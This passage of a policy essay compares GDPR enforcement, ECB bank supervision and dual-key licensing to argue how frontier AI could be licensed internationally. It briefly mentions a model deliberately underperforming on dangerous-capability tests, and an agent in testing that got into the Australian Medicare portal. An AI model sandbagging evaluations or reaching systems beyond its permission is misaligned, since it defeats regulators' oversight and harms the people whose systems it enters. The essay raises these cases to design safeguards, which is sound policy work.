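The deadline for a draft decision also starts to run only after someone complains, and people can complain only about the use of their own data. Other regulators can ask the lead regulator to investigate without a complaint, but the law sets no deadline for opening an investigation. The same rules would be a serious weakness in AI licensing, because people often cannot know that a model has put them at risk.

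### When a regulator can't wait

Article 66 lets a regulator that isn't the lead act faster in exceptional circumstances. It may take temporary measures on its own territory for up to three months, and can then ask the Board for an urgent decision that applies everywhere.

Norway, which follows the GDPR although it isn't in the EU, used this power in July 2023. Its regulator temporarily banned Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertising without their consent, and later fined it for each day it didn't comply. In October the Board told Ireland to extend the ban within two weeks to all the countries covered by the GDPR. The normal procedure had taken more than four years to reach a decision on the same complaints about advertising. Norway and the Board took less than four months, though they could use the earlier legal findings.

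The urgent route doesn't always work. In 2021 the regulator in Hamburg temporarily banned Facebook from using some WhatsApp data, but the Board found no urgent need for final measures and asked Ireland to investigate instead.

Italy's treatment of ChatGPT suggests how fast a national regulator can act when it doesn't have to defer to a lead regulator. OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU in March 2023, so the one-stop-shop didn't apply. After a data leak that month, the Italian regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked the service in Italy. It restored access about four weeks later after making changes. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for its European users, and Ireland's regulator became its lead regulator.

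### Who gains from a slow decision?

Under the GDPR, a company can usually continue a disputed practice until a regulator tells it to stop. If the practice earns €50 million a month, the company earns €1.65 billion from it during a 33-month inquiry, more than the largest fine in the table. A government that wanted to help the company could do so by giving its regulator too few staff, without the regulator having to approve anything.

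Licensing reverses this, because delay costs the developer money. A home state that wants to help its developer will press for a quick approval. Other states can deal with that more easily than with delay, since a hasty approval gives them a decision to examine and object to. An order for more tests would also have more force than such an order had in the Meta cases, because if the lead regulator put off the work, it would keep a company from its own country waiting.

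Reviewers could then also misuse delay. In the WhatsApp case, about nine months passed between the first draft and the final decision. If a frontier developer had to wait that long after its regulator was ready to approve, a competitor might release a better model, so the competitor's home state would have a reason to object. Reviewers therefore need deadlines too. The GDPR treats silence after four weeks as agreement, which keeps cases moving, but this would be risky for frontier models because few regulators could assess one in that time. A permanent review team would help, especially if the lead regulator sent it the test plan at the beginning instead of waiting until the draft decision was ready.

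The system also needs a rule for when the lead regulator misses its deadline. Automatic approval would reward a regulator for doing nothing, which is the same problem as under the GDPR. If the licence stayed on hold, a weak regulator could block a safe model indefinitely. It would be better to pass the application to another national regulator while the developer continues to wait for a licence.

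But delay hurts the developer only until the licence is granted. Once a model is on the market, it stays there until someone suspends it, so a slow inquiry into a serious incident helps the developer, just as it does under the GDPR. Host states would then need a power like Norway's to act within their own borders for a few months while the others decide.

A developer may claim that its new model isn't capable enough to need a licence, and its home regulator may be happy to agree. The other states would then have no draft decision to review, much as they have none when a privacy regulator never opens an investigation. They would need a right to challenge the developer's claim and get a binding answer within weeks, with training or release on hold in the meantime.

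## Should an international body supervise only the largest developers?

An international body could supervise the few developers that matter most to other states and leave the rest to their national regulators. The EU has divided bank supervision this way since November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) began to supervise the euro area's largest banks directly. Governments agreed to this after the financial crisis, which many people blamed partly on lenient national supervisors. The ECB and the national supervisors together form the Single Supervisory Mechanism.

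### How the EU decides which banks are significant

Article 6(4) of the European Union's Regulation 1024/2013 contains the significance test. The ECB normally supervises a bank directly if at least one of these conditions is true:

- The bank's assets exceed €30 billion.
- Its assets exceed 20% of its home state's GDP and are worth at least €5 billion.
- It is one of the three most significant banks in its state.
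- It has asked for or received direct help from one of the European rescue funds.
- Its national supervisor considers it important to the domestic economy, and the ECB agrees after examining it.

The ECB may also choose to supervise a bank that has subsidiaries in several participating states and does much of its business across borders.

The ECB directly supervises only the banking groups that count as significant, about 5% of the total. According to its *Significance Assessment* (2025), 112 groups were significant on 1 January 2026 and 2,139 were less significant. But the significant groups hold most of the sector's assets. In 2017, the 125 banks the ECB then supervised held 82%, according to *EU court rejects rare challenge to ECB authority by German bank*.

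The test considers more than size. At the end of 2025, 17 of the 111 significant groups in the ECB's (2026) statistics had assets below €30 billion. A bank of that size would be unremarkable in Germany but could do great damage to the economy of Malta or Lithuania.

A bank can't avoid direct ECB supervision by dividing itself into smaller companies, because the ECB itself calculates the assets of the whole group. Shrinking doesn't end that supervision immediately either. Ireland's Permanent tsb left the ECB's list in 2019 only after three consecutive years in which it met none of the conditions for direct supervision, according to riskcompliance.biz's *ECB will directly supervise 119 banks in 2019*. Barclays Bank Ireland joined the list on the same day, after its national supervisor asked the ECB to take it on before an expected expansion due to Brexit.

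### How the ECB and national supervisors share the work

Each significant bank has a joint supervisory team with staff from the ECB and the national authorities. An ECB official leads the team and usually comes from a different country than the bank. The national staff know the bank and the local law, while the leader has less reason to protect the bank for the sake of the home economy. Draft decisions go to a Supervisory Board on which every participating state's supervisor has a seat, so the home state can argue for its bank but has no veto.

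National authorities supervise the smaller banks from day to day, while the ECB sets the framework and monitors them, according to The Brussels Times' *New ECB supervision head appointed amid shifting focus on smaller banks*. The ECB can give national authorities general instructions on how to treat a category of banks. It can also demand information and inspect a small bank itself.

Article 6(5)(b) gives the ECB its strongest power over smaller banks. The ECB may take over the supervision of any of them when this is necessary for "consistent application of high supervisory standards". It must first consult the national authority but doesn't need that authority's consent. In 2025 the ECB used this power to keep supervising the Lithuanian bank Artea when it no longer qualified as one of the country's three most significant banks. The ECB had also used it to supervise Revolut's European holding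 company, another Lithuanian group, before the company's assets passed the €5 billion and 20% thresholds.

Unlike certification and peer review, a joint team would let its foreign members see the evidence behind each decision about a developer. But it would remove the "firewall" that Trager and colleagues want between AI laboratories and foreign inspectors. The United States would have to let a team led by, say, a Dutch or Indian official read OpenAI's test results and question its engineers.

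### The L-Bank case

Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, or L-Bank, is a development bank owned by a German state. It had €75 billion in assets in 2017, two and a half times the threshold, but its legal position made insolvency practically impossible. The regulation allows exceptions in "particular circumstances", and L-Bank argued that it qualified because German supervision was sufficient for such a safe bank.

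The General Court of the European Union dismissed L-Bank's case because the bank had tried to prove only that the German authorities would supervise it well enough. According to the court's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by the Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2017), a bank above the threshold can stay under national supervision only if national supervisors would do the job better than the European Central Bank.

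L-Bank appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union and lost again in *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019). It argued that no bank could ever prove what the General Court demanded. The Court of Justice answered that nothing prevented a bank from offering such proof, but that L-Bank's general remarks about the variety of laws it worked under fell far short of it.

The case also raised the question of who holds the power to supervise small banks. The Court of Justice held that the ECB has exclusive competence over all banks for the tasks in the regulation, and that national authorities carry out some of those tasks under its control. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, however, held in July 2019 that national authorities had kept their own powers over smaller banks. An AI treaty would need to settle in advance whether the power belongs to the central body or the states.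 The central body could then take a case back when it distrusts a national regulator if the power is its own, but would need a specific legal ground each time if the power belongs to the states.

In December 2018, while L-Bank's appeal was still pending, EU finance ministers agreed on a reform package that exempted the German promotional banks (BaFin, *EU finance ministers agree on reforms*, 2019). The ECB then stopped supervising L-Bank and two others (ECB, 2019). The exemption was defensible, since these banks have public tasks and L-Bank at least carried little risk. But it shows that governments can change a test when their own institutions fail it. In AI, a home state might propose an exemption for research models or military suppliers, and its largest developers could then reorganise to qualify.

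### Did central supervision make banks more careful?

Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2019), in *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking*, studied this with credit registers from 15 European countries. The registers record which bank has lent how much to which company, and the data contain more than 280 million observations from June 2012 to December 2017. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

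log(loan) = fixed effects + δQ + θS + λ(Q × S) + error.

Q is the share of a company's borrowing on which payments are more than 90 days late. S is 1 if the ECB supervises the bank directly and 0 if it doesn't, so it is 0 for every bank before November 2014. If λ is negative, ECB supervision made banks cut lending to companies with bad payment records.

Risky companies may have wanted fewer loans after 2014, so simply comparing lending before and after that year could mislead. The fixed effects address this by comparing loans from different banks to the same company at the same time. If the ECB-supervised bank cuts its loan and the nationally supervised bank doesn't, weaker demand from the company can't explain the difference.

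λ turned out to be negative. For a company whose payment record was one standard deviation worse, central supervision reduced lending by about 8% in countries that the debt crisis had hit hard, such as Italy and Spain, and by about 5% elsewhere. Lending to companies without late payments rose by 11% to 15%. The effect on risky lending was similar when the researchers compared only the three smallest ECB-supervised banks in each country with the three largest nationally supervised ones. Banks in the Czech Republic and Romania, where the ECB had not taken over supervision, showed no such change.

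This is good evidence that the change of supervisor mattered. It's less clear which part of the change caused the effect, because the ECB also examined the balance sheets of the banks it was about to supervise. It published the results only nine days before it took over, and a single thorough examination might have produced some of the effect. Three of the four researchers worked at the ECB, although they wrote in their own names, and they left out some countries, including Ireland, because of data problems.

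The results only partly support the idea that supervisors favour national champions. The effect was much stronger for giant banks, with assets of several hundred billion euros, and for banks in countries with weaker public institutions. But it was no stronger for banks that were simply the largest in their own country, although national supervisors should be most tempted to go easy on them. Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking*, later added two other explanations: the skills and resources of national supervisors, and the number of jobs in the borrowers' industries. The second suggests that national supervisors were protecting local employment.

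Central supervision also had drawbacks. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017), in *The unintended consequences of the launch of the single supervisory mechanism*, found that significant banks cut their lending more than other banks did around the mechanism's launch, to shrink their balance sheets and raise their capital ratios. Some healthy businesses may have lost credit because their bank wanted to look safe to its new supervisor. This effect could have been temporary. Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer (2026), in *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers*, used data from 2010 to 2021 and found steadier loan growth at the banks under the ECB. AI developers might likewise delay useful models before a first central review, and regulators should expect complaints about this even if the review works well.

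### Failures among the smaller banks

Some of the banks that the EU left to national supervisors have failed. In 2019 Latvia's supervisor asked the ECB to take over supervision of PNB Banka, and the ECB later declared the bank "failing or likely to fail" (ECB 2019). In March 2021 Greensill Bank, a small German lender under national supervision, collapsed after it couldn't prove the existence of claims that made up a large part of its balance sheet. German deposit insurers paid out billions of euros.

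These cases show that the takeover power helps only if somebody notices the problem early. The Latvian authority asked for help, but a regulator that is protecting a company has no reason to ask. Direct ECB supervision might not have prevented these problems either. Spain's Banco Popular failed under it in 2017, and Latvia's ABLV in 2018.

### Which measures would work for AI?

An international body could sort developers by how much computation they use, what their models can do, how many users they have, or how important they are to their home country's economy.

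A regulator can know how much computation a model will use before training starts, at least if the developer reports its plans honestly. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved each year, an ability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it.

Measured capability indicates danger more directly, but regulators can measure it only once a model exists, which is too late to decide who should license the training run. The result also depends on the test, and a model may deliberately underperform on it.

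The number of users measures how many people a faulty product could affect. It is zero for a model in testing, such as the agent that got into the Australian Medicare portal, and it may stay zero for a powerful model that a company keeps for its own research.

The more important a developer is to its home economy, the more its government has to lose by refusing it a licence. That is a good reason to give the decision to an international body, even though a developer's economic importance doesn't measure how dangerous its AI is.

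Consider a body that takes charge of a developer if any one of these conditions is true:

- It plans a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.
- One of its models scores above 50 out of 100 on an agreed test of dangerous abilities.
- It has more than 100 million monthly users outside its home state.
- Its annual revenue exceeds both $1 billion and 1% of its home state's GDP.

The table applies these conditions to three invented developers.

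| | Aster | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | general assistant | office software | biology model |
| Largest training run (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Score for dangerous abilities | 62 | 35 | 58 |
| Monthly users abroad | 200 million | 20 million | 5,000 |
| Annual revenue | $50 billion | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Revenue as share of home GDP | 0.17% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
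| Supervisor | central body | national regulator | central body |

Aster is the most obvious national champion in the table, but it meets only three of the conditions and fails the one about its home economy. Its home state has a GDP of $30 trillion, so it would need more than $300 billion in revenue to pass 1%. A test based on GDP would exclude leading developers in the United States and China unless the percentage were very low. The EU avoids this problem with a fixed €30 billion threshold, and an AI body could add a fixed revenue threshold too.

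Birch stays with its national regulator, but this depends on where it is based. If it moved to a country with a GDP of $40 billion, its revenue would be 5% of GDP and the central body would take over its supervision. This would give developers that want to avoid central supervision a reason to settle in a large economy.

Cedar's case is the most worrying. Its training run used 1/150 as much computation as Aster's, and only its test score brings it under the central body's supervision. Banking offers little guidance here, because a small bank usually does limited damage when it fails. A small developer could publish a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and nobody could recall the copies. Cedar's home regulator might also avoid running the test because it would prefer not to know the result, so the central body would need a right to test small developers' models at random, much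 as the ECB may inspect small banks.

### How could a developer avoid the test?

Aster could divide its training into four runs of 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each at a different subsidiary, with each later run continuing from the previous run's model. No single run would pass the threshold, but the final model would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The international body could prevent this by counting all the computation that went into a model across the whole corporate group, as the ECB counts assets across a banking group.

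Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model learns much of what the large one can do, with far less training computation. If states license only releases, Aster could keep the large model in its laboratory and release only the small one, whose training took a modest number of FLOP. The body would have to add the large model's training computation to the small model's total, or require a licence for the large model's training run.

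Aster could also sell its assistant through foreign partners under their brands and report only the partners as its customers. Counting everyone who uses the model, under any brand, would solve that.

A developer that lowers its score may be avoiding supervision or doing what the rules intend. Cedar should go back to its national regulator if removing data about dangerous viruses has made its model less dangerous, but not if it has only trained the model to fail the test. The body could keep Cedar under supervision while trying to bring out any hidden ability by other methods, such as training the model further. The three-year wait in banking would be too long, since a model can fall far behind the frontier in less time than that. Releasing developers after, for example, two clean tests six months apart would fit the pace of AI better.

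### When almost every developer is significant

The EU's division leaves national authorities with about 95% of banking groups. A similar test for frontier AI would leave them with very little, because only a few companies build the most capable models and nearly all of them would qualify for international supervision. The American and Chinese governments would give up their most important decisions, while most other states would gain a vote on foreign companies without giving up any such decisions. The EU spreads the loss of control more evenly by also centralizing supervision of the three most significant banks in each participating country, but applying that rule to AI would waste the central body's time on minor developers in states with no frontier company.

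Dividing licensing by model instead of by developer could leave more decisions to national regulators. The international body would decide on a model only if it was clearly more capable in some dangerous field than any model the body had already examined, and national regulators would decide on the rest. If 12 developers each released five models a year and six of the 60 models met this test, the international body would handle 10% of the cases. Developers might advance in small steps to avoid international review, so new models should always be compared with those the international body has examined, not with models approved only by national regulators.

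This arrangement would put foreign reviewers where they are most useful, but it would also bring them in when a developer's secrets are most valuable and its home state would resist most strongly.

### What the euro states already shared

The states that accepted ECB supervision already had a common currency, a central bank and a court whose judgments they were used to obeying. National supervisors must follow the ECB's instructions, and the ECB can fine a bank that breaks directly applicable EU rules. An international AI body would start without any of this and would depend on the developer's home state to enforce its decisions.

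The euro states also got something in return for accepting a common supervisor, because their leaders agreed in June 2012 that European rescue money could go directly to troubled banks once an effective one existed. States that might have to pay for each other's banks had good reason to want a say in how those banks behaved. No such bargain exists for AI, though access to foreign markets might serve as the incentive.

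The banking rules include an arrangement for EU states outside the euro that may be closer to what the United States or China could accept. Such a state can join the ECB's system if it promises that its authorities will carry out the ECB's decisions. It has no seat on the ECB's Governing Council, which can object to the Supervisory Board's draft decisions, but in exceptional cases it can ask to leave immediately if it disagrees with a draft. A similar exit in an AI treaty would make joining less risky for a powerful state. But the state could also leave when the body was about to refuse its leading developer a licence, so the other members would have to agree beforehand to stop recognising licences issued by a state that did so.

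## What changes when both a national and an international approval are required?

The EU's significance test determines who supervises a bank from day to day, but not who licenses it. Every new bank in the euro area, however small, needs the support of both its national supervisor and the ECB. This is *dual-key approval*, a name borrowed from weapons that fire only if two people turn their keys. A deep-sea mining company similarly needs both a sponsoring state and a contract with an international authority.

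If a frontier AI licence required both national and international approval, the home state could still refuse one on its own, but it would need the international body's agreement to grant one.

### Choices in the design

Two systems can both require two approvals and still work very differently. Their designers have to settle at least six points.

- The authorities can decide in sequence, with the international body starting only after the home regulator has approved, or in parallel, with both starting on the same day.
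- The international body can have full grounds for refusal, which means any reason the home regulator could have used, or limited grounds, such as failure in an agreed test.
- Each authority can have a fixed deadline or as much time as it wants.
- If an authority misses its deadline, its silence can count as approval or as refusal.
- Once the licence is in force, either authority may be able to suspend it alone, or they may have to agree.
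- Developers can appeal to a national court, to an international tribunal, or to a different one for each authority.

### How a euro-area bank gets its licence

Article 14 of the European Union's Regulation 1024/2013 sets out the procedure. The ECB's *Guide to assessments of licence applications* (2019), which the ECB was revising in 2026, explains how it works in practice.

1. The bank applies to the national authority of the state where it will be based.
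2. The national authority and the ECB both examine the application, and either can ask for more information.
3. If the bank doesn't meet the conditions in national law, the national authority refuses the licence. The ECB has no say in this.
4. If the bank does meet them, the national authority sends a draft approval to the ECB and to the bank.
5. The ECB has ten working days to object, and it can extend this once by another ten in justified cases. It may object only if the bank fails the conditions in EU law, and it must give its reasons in writing.
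6. If the ECB doesn't object in time, the draft counts as the ECB's own decision.

Ten days would be too short to investigate a bank, but the ECB can manage because its staff have usually followed the case for months by then. They may also collect information from the applicant themselves. The national authority must send its draft at least 20 working days before its own time limit expires, according to the legal database Better Regulation, so even an extended ECB review need not make the process longer. The whole procedure should take no more than 12 months.

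The authorities can also approve a bank with conditions, which it must meet before the licence takes effect, or with obligations, which apply afterwards. An AI body could use both. It might let a training run begin only after the developer had disconnected its test computers from the internet, and then require the developer to report any escape within hours. The body could then approve some runs that it would otherwise refuse over a single fixable problem.

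It is hard to tell how often the ECB stops a bank that a national authority would have licensed. The ECB received 14 licence applications in 2025, and 113 in the five years from 2021. In 2025 one applicant withdrew after a negative assessment, but the ECB doesn't report which authority found the problem. Counting only formal refusals would also understate the ECB's influence. When it signals that it may reject a proposed bank director, for example, the bank tends to withdraw the name. This happened 30 times in 2025.

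### Which court reviews a decision made by two authorities?

Silvio Berlusconi, a former Italian prime minister, held about 30% of the financial company Mediolanum through his own company, Fininvest. After his conviction for tax fraud, the Bank of Italy ruled that he no longer had the good reputation the law required, and in 2014 it ordered Fininvest to sell the part of its stake above 9.99% within 30 months. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, annulled the order in March 2016 because it applied new rules to an old shareholding. By then Mediolanum had merged into its subsidiary, Banca Mediolanum, so Fininvest owned shares in a bank directly.

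The Bank of Italy and the ECB decided that this was a new acquisition and needed approval. Large shareholdings come under Article 15 of the regulation. The national authority proposes approval or refusal, and the ECB makes the decision in both cases, unlike in the licensing procedure. The Bank of Italy proposed refusal, and the ECB agreed in October 2016. Berlusconi and Fininvest then challenged the ECB's decision in the EU's General Court and the Bank of Italy's proposal in the Council of State.

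The Council of State asked the EU's Court of Justice which courts had jurisdiction. The court's *The Court of Justice alone has jurisdiction to determine whether the legality* (2018) explains that the answer, in case C-219/17, depends on who actually makes the decision. If a national authority's act binds the EU institution, national courts review that act. If the EU institution makes the final decision alone and can depart from the national proposal, only the EU courts may review it. They also examine any faults in the national authority's work that could affect the result. The judges wanted a single review so that an Italian court and an EU court would not reach opposite conclusions about the same decision.

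By the same reasoning, if the national authority rejects a bank's application on its own, the bank should go to a national court, since no EU institution took that decision. If the ECB rejects the application, the bank should go to the EU courts.

Even under the rule, the Court of Justice took until September 2024 to annul the ECB's refusal, almost eight years after it was issued. According to the court's *Prudential supervision of credit institutions* (2024), Fininvest had not acquired anything in 2016. The Bank of Italy's order had suspended Fininvest's voting rights until a sale that never happened, so the company had kept shares it already owned before the rules existed. Berlusconi had died the year before the judgment, and his heirs finished the case.

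An AI treaty would need a tribunal that can examine the home regulator's file as well as the international body's decision. Otherwise, if the body refused a licence because of a badly run test in the home regulator's report, the developer's national court might say that it can't review an international decision, and the tribunal might say that it can't review a national report.

### How much does the international approval add?

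Suppose a home regulator approves 60% of unsafe training runs, perhaps because it is protecting a national champion. An international body with its own evidence approves 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the share that gets both approvals is

0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12%.

Now suppose the body only reads the home regulator's file. It notices some weaknesses but approves half of the unsafe runs that the home regulator approved. The share that gets through is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, or 30%. In general,

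unsafe runs approved = home regulator's approval rate × body's approval rate *among the runs the home regulator approved*.

An international body can look strict on average and still add little if the home regulator would have refused most of the same runs. Even separate tests don't make their mistakes fully independent, because some dangers are hard for anyone to find. Suppose half of the unsafe runs involve such dangers. The home regulator approves 90% of these and 30% of the other unsafe runs, while the body approves 35% and 5%. On average, they still approve 60% and 20% of unsafe runs. But if their mistakes are independent only within each group, 16.5% of unsafe runs get both approvals, compared with 12% if their mistakes were fully independent.

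| Arrangement | Calculation | Unsafe runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Home regulator alone | 0.6 | 60% |
| Body reads the home regulator's file | 0.6 × 0.5 | 30% |
| Body has its own evidence, but some dangers are hard for both to find | ½ × (0.9 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.05) | 16.5% |
| Body has its own evidence and makes independent mistakes | 0.6 × 0.2 | 12% |

The rates in the table are invented, but the order of the rows doesn't depend much on them. A second approval helps only to the extent that it rests on independent evidence. In the Berlusconi case, the Bank of Italy and the ECB took the same mistaken view of what had happened to the shares, so the ECB's decision didn't correct the mistake.

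Requiring two approvals also blocks more safe runs. If the home regulator wrongly refuses 5% of them and the international body independently refuses 10%, both approve 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, so 14.5% are blocked.

Whether requiring a second approval is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe runs are. Suppose ten of 100 applications are unsafe. Adding a second body with its own evidence stops 4.8 more unsafe runs and about 8.6 more safe ones, so it is worthwhile if an unsafe run does at least 1.8 times as much harm as the loss of a safe one. If only one application in 100 is unsafe, the second body stops about 0.5 more unsafe runs and 9.4 more safe ones, and the harm has to be about 20 times as large. The second approval still seems worthwhile for runs that might produce a model able to help make a biological weapon, especially since a developer can correct its plans and apply again, but it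 would not be worthwhile for ordinary software.

Before a training run starts, the international body has no model to test, so it needs other sources of independent evidence. It could inspect the data centre's security, test the developer's previous model, and make its approval depend on tests of unfinished versions at agreed points during the run. If it approved runs based only on the developer's written plan, it would be close to the 30% case.

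### Delay and secrets

Developers will object that two examinations take longer than one. If the home regulator needs 60 days and the body needs 40, a decision takes 100 days when they work in sequence and 60 when they work in parallel. Working in parallel means the body examines some applications that the home regulator will refuse anyway. With the rates above and ten unsafe runs in 100, that is 8.5 applications out of 100, which is a small waste to save 40 days on each decision.

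The danger to secrets is harder to address. The American and Chinese governments are unlikely to let foreign officials copy an AI developer's records or inspect its offices without warning, both of which the ECB can do at a bank.

But the body can still help without full access. Suppose it tests the model itself without seeing the weights or the training methods, and so approves 35% of unsafe runs instead of 20%. Then 0.6 × 0.35 = 21% get through, which is worse than 12% but better than the 30% that pass when the body relies on the home regulator's complete file. If the home state will share only a little, the body should probably ask to run a few tests of its own before asking for copies of the home regulator's papers. Its examiners could work at the developer's premises and take away only the scores.

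### Shared responsibility

When a run needs approval from two authorities, each has a reason to work less hard. The home regulator can assume that the international body will catch any mistakes, and the body can assume that the home regulator knows its own companies. If this raised the home regulator's approval rate for unsafe runs from 60% to 90%, and the body's from 20% to 60%, then 54% of unsafe runs would get both approvals, only slightly fewer than the 60% the home regulator originally approved by itself.

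After an accident, each authority could also blame the other. The banking procedure makes this easier than it should be, because the ECB must explain an objection in writing but can let a draft take effect by staying silent, without giving reasons. The public then can't tell whether anyone at the ECB had doubts.

An AI body should therefore have to give its approval in writing and list the tests it ran itself. The two authorities could also record their verdicts before seeing each other's, but only if they decide in parallel. If they decide in sequence, the body knows that the home regulator has already said yes, and it's tempting to agree with a regulator that has spent two months on the case.

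### Could a rival block a competitor?

A government with its own AI industry gains if the international body refuses or delays approval for a foreign competitor. The risk of obstruction is greatest if approval requires the consent of a named rival, as in a published treaty draft that requires both American and Chinese inspectors to agree. Each country could then block the other's developers. That may suit people who want very few training runs, but it would make most governments reluctant to join.

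It helps to limit the grounds on which the international body can refuse a licence. The ECB can refuse a bank only by naming a legal condition that the applicant fails. It can't refuse because Europe has too many banks or because a French bank would prefer less competition. An AI body could similarly be allowed to refuse only if the model failed an agreed test, the developer's security is too weak, the application leaves out required evidence, or the developer changed its plans after the examination. The ground for missing evidence is essential, because otherwise a home regulator could protect its developer by withholding evidence from the international body.

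A fixed list will miss dangers that nobody expected when the states wrote it. The treaty could also let the body refuse on unlisted grounds, but only by a larger majority and only for about 60 days. The members would then have to either add the danger to the list or let the application continue.

Limits on the grounds for refusal also depend on common standards. The ECB must apply national laws with different requirements, and according to its guide, national authorities interpreted the licensing rules differently in the first years. Vague standards would allow a rival to refuse almost any developer, just as they allow a lenient home regulator to approve almost any.

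A technical panel could decide factual questions, such as whether the model passed the test, and the political members would have no power to change its findings. States could exclude experts from the home state and from countries with competing developers, though that would rule out many people who understand frontier models. It may be better to let these experts give evidence without a vote.

Outsiders couldn't quickly detect a biased panel from its refusal rates. Suppose the body normally refuses 10% of safe runs but refuses six out of 20 from one developer. The chance of six or more refusals through bad luck is only about 1%, so the result would be suspicious. But a developer that starts four runs a year would need five years to make 20 applications. If the body published its reasons for each refusal, outsiders could check them much sooner.

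The international body's voting rule also affects how often safe runs are blocked. If any one of 15 members can block a licence, and each has an independent 5% chance of blocking a safe run for selfish reasons, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Requiring several votes to refuse a licence removes most of this risk, though less of it when allies vote together, as they often do.

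Suppose the home state and its allies have four of the 15 votes, its main rival and that rival's allies have four, and seven members are neutral. The rival has to persuade four neutral members if a refusal needs eight votes, but only one if it needs five. Under the eight-vote rule, the home state can't protect its own developer with only its allies' votes either, because it also needs four neutral members to prevent a refusal. The eight-vote rule works only if enough members are neutral, and a country that depends on American or Chinese models may not feel free to vote against the companies that make them.

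### What if the authorities can't agree?

In a dual-key system, a disagreement normally means no licence. This rule is clear, and it gives the right result when a model is unsafe. But it also means that anyone who can stop the international body from deciding can block licences, for instance by withholding its budget or keeping seats on its panel empty.

The banking rule avoids this by treating silence as approval, as the GDPR does. That is reasonable for a new bank, which is usually small and which supervisors can correct later, but too risky for a new frontier model. Silence at the deadline could instead count as approval only if the model was no more capable than those the body had already examined. The file for a more capable model could go to a standing panel with ten working days to decide by majority, and the developer would have to wait. The ECB began to make a similar distinction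 in 2025, with faster processing for less complex cases.

A softer arrangement would let the home regulator go ahead after considering the international body's objection. The EU does this for some of the extra capital that national authorities require banks to hold. The authorities notify the ECB ten working days in advance, and it has five working days to object with reasons. They must consider those reasons but may then proceed. Governments would accept this arrangement more easily, but the international body could no longer block a licence. A home state determined to help its national champion would issue the licence despite the objection.

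The regulation also gives a way out to states that join the ECB's system without using the euro. If such a state disputes an objection and the ECB's Governing Council insists on it, the state may declare that it won't be bound by the resulting decision. The ECB then considers whether to suspend or end the state's membership, taking into account whether the state's own measures are "equally effective" and avoid favouring its banks. An AI treaty could copy this. The United States could license a model over the body's refusal, but it would have to show that its own safeguards were as good, and the other members could stop recognising its licences if they weren't. A government might accept that risk for a model it thought important enough.

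### Who can suspend the licence later?

A bank licence that requires approval from both a national authority and the ECB can be withdrawn only by the ECB. The national authority can propose withdrawal, and the ECB may accept or reject the proposal, according to Better Regulation's *Article 83 ECB decision on the withdrawal of an authorisation*. If the ECB wants to withdraw a licence on its own initiative, it must consult the national authority at least 25 working days before it decides, or five in urgent cases, as Better Regulation sets out. National authorities responsible for winding up failed banks can also ask the ECB to wait if a sudden withdrawal would threaten financial stability. The ECB then waits for an agreed period, but it can go ahead if those authorities don't take the steps needed to keep the system stable.

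These precautions make sense for banks, because losing a licence can make a struggling bank fail and spread losses to others. They would be dangerous for AI, because an agent that is breaking into computers can do a great deal of damage in five working days. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government got Anthropic to switch off two models within hours.

For AI, either authority should be able to suspend a licence alone and immediately for a short period, such as 14 days. Both would have to agree to restore it sooner, and the tribunal would decide whether a longer suspension was justified. A rival could abuse this power too, so the voting rules for refusals should also apply to any suspension by the international body, with members voting remotely within hours. The suspension order could exempt hospitals and other essential users if the fault didn't affect them. During a training run, the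 developer could save its progress and pause, so a mistaken suspension would delay the run by two weeks and leave some chips idle.

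## Can a state be made answerable for the developers it sponsors?

When two authorities approve the same project, each can blame the other after an accident. The law on deep-sea mining reduces this problem by giving the state that sponsors a company its own legal duties. If the state neglects those duties, it may have to pay for the resulting damage.

### How a company gets permission to mine

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) treats the minerals of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as "the common heritage of mankind". The International Seabed Authority, made up of the convention's parties, controls mining there. A private company gets a state's sponsorship and a contract with the Authority in five steps.

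1. The company gets a certificate of sponsorship from the state whose nationality it holds. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. No state has to sponsor anyone.
2. The company sends the Authority a plan of work with an assessment of its environmental effects.
3. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts, examines the plan and makes a recommendation.
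4. The Council, which has 36 member states, decides. If the experts recommend approval, the Council can refuse only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its groups of states. If it doesn't decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan counts as approved.
5. The company signs a contract with the Authority. The sponsor doesn't sign it but must ensure that the company keeps to it.

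The voting rule makes it hard for a rival state to block a company that satisfies the experts. It also lets the Council approve a plan by doing nothing, which for a new frontier model would be as risky under this rule as under the banking procedure.

Sponsorship is necessary because the convention binds only states. The sponsoring state has to turn the convention's rules into duties that its own courts and officials can enforce against the developer.

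### Why Nauru asked for advice

In 2008 Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsored the company Nauru Ocean Resources. Tonga sponsored a similar one. Nauru had assumed that it could limit the cost of any claims, but it came to fear that this cost could far exceed its means. It told the International Seabed Authority that a country that mines its own land generally risks only what it already has, while a sponsor could end up "losing more than it actually has".

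Nauru proposed in March 2010 that the Authority ask for a legal opinion. The Authority's Council sent three general questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS): what duties sponsoring states have, when they are liable, and what measures they must take. The Chamber's 11 judges answered unanimously on 1 February 2011, in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). The opinion isn't binding, but it remains the leading account of what sponsorship means.

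### What a sponsor has to do

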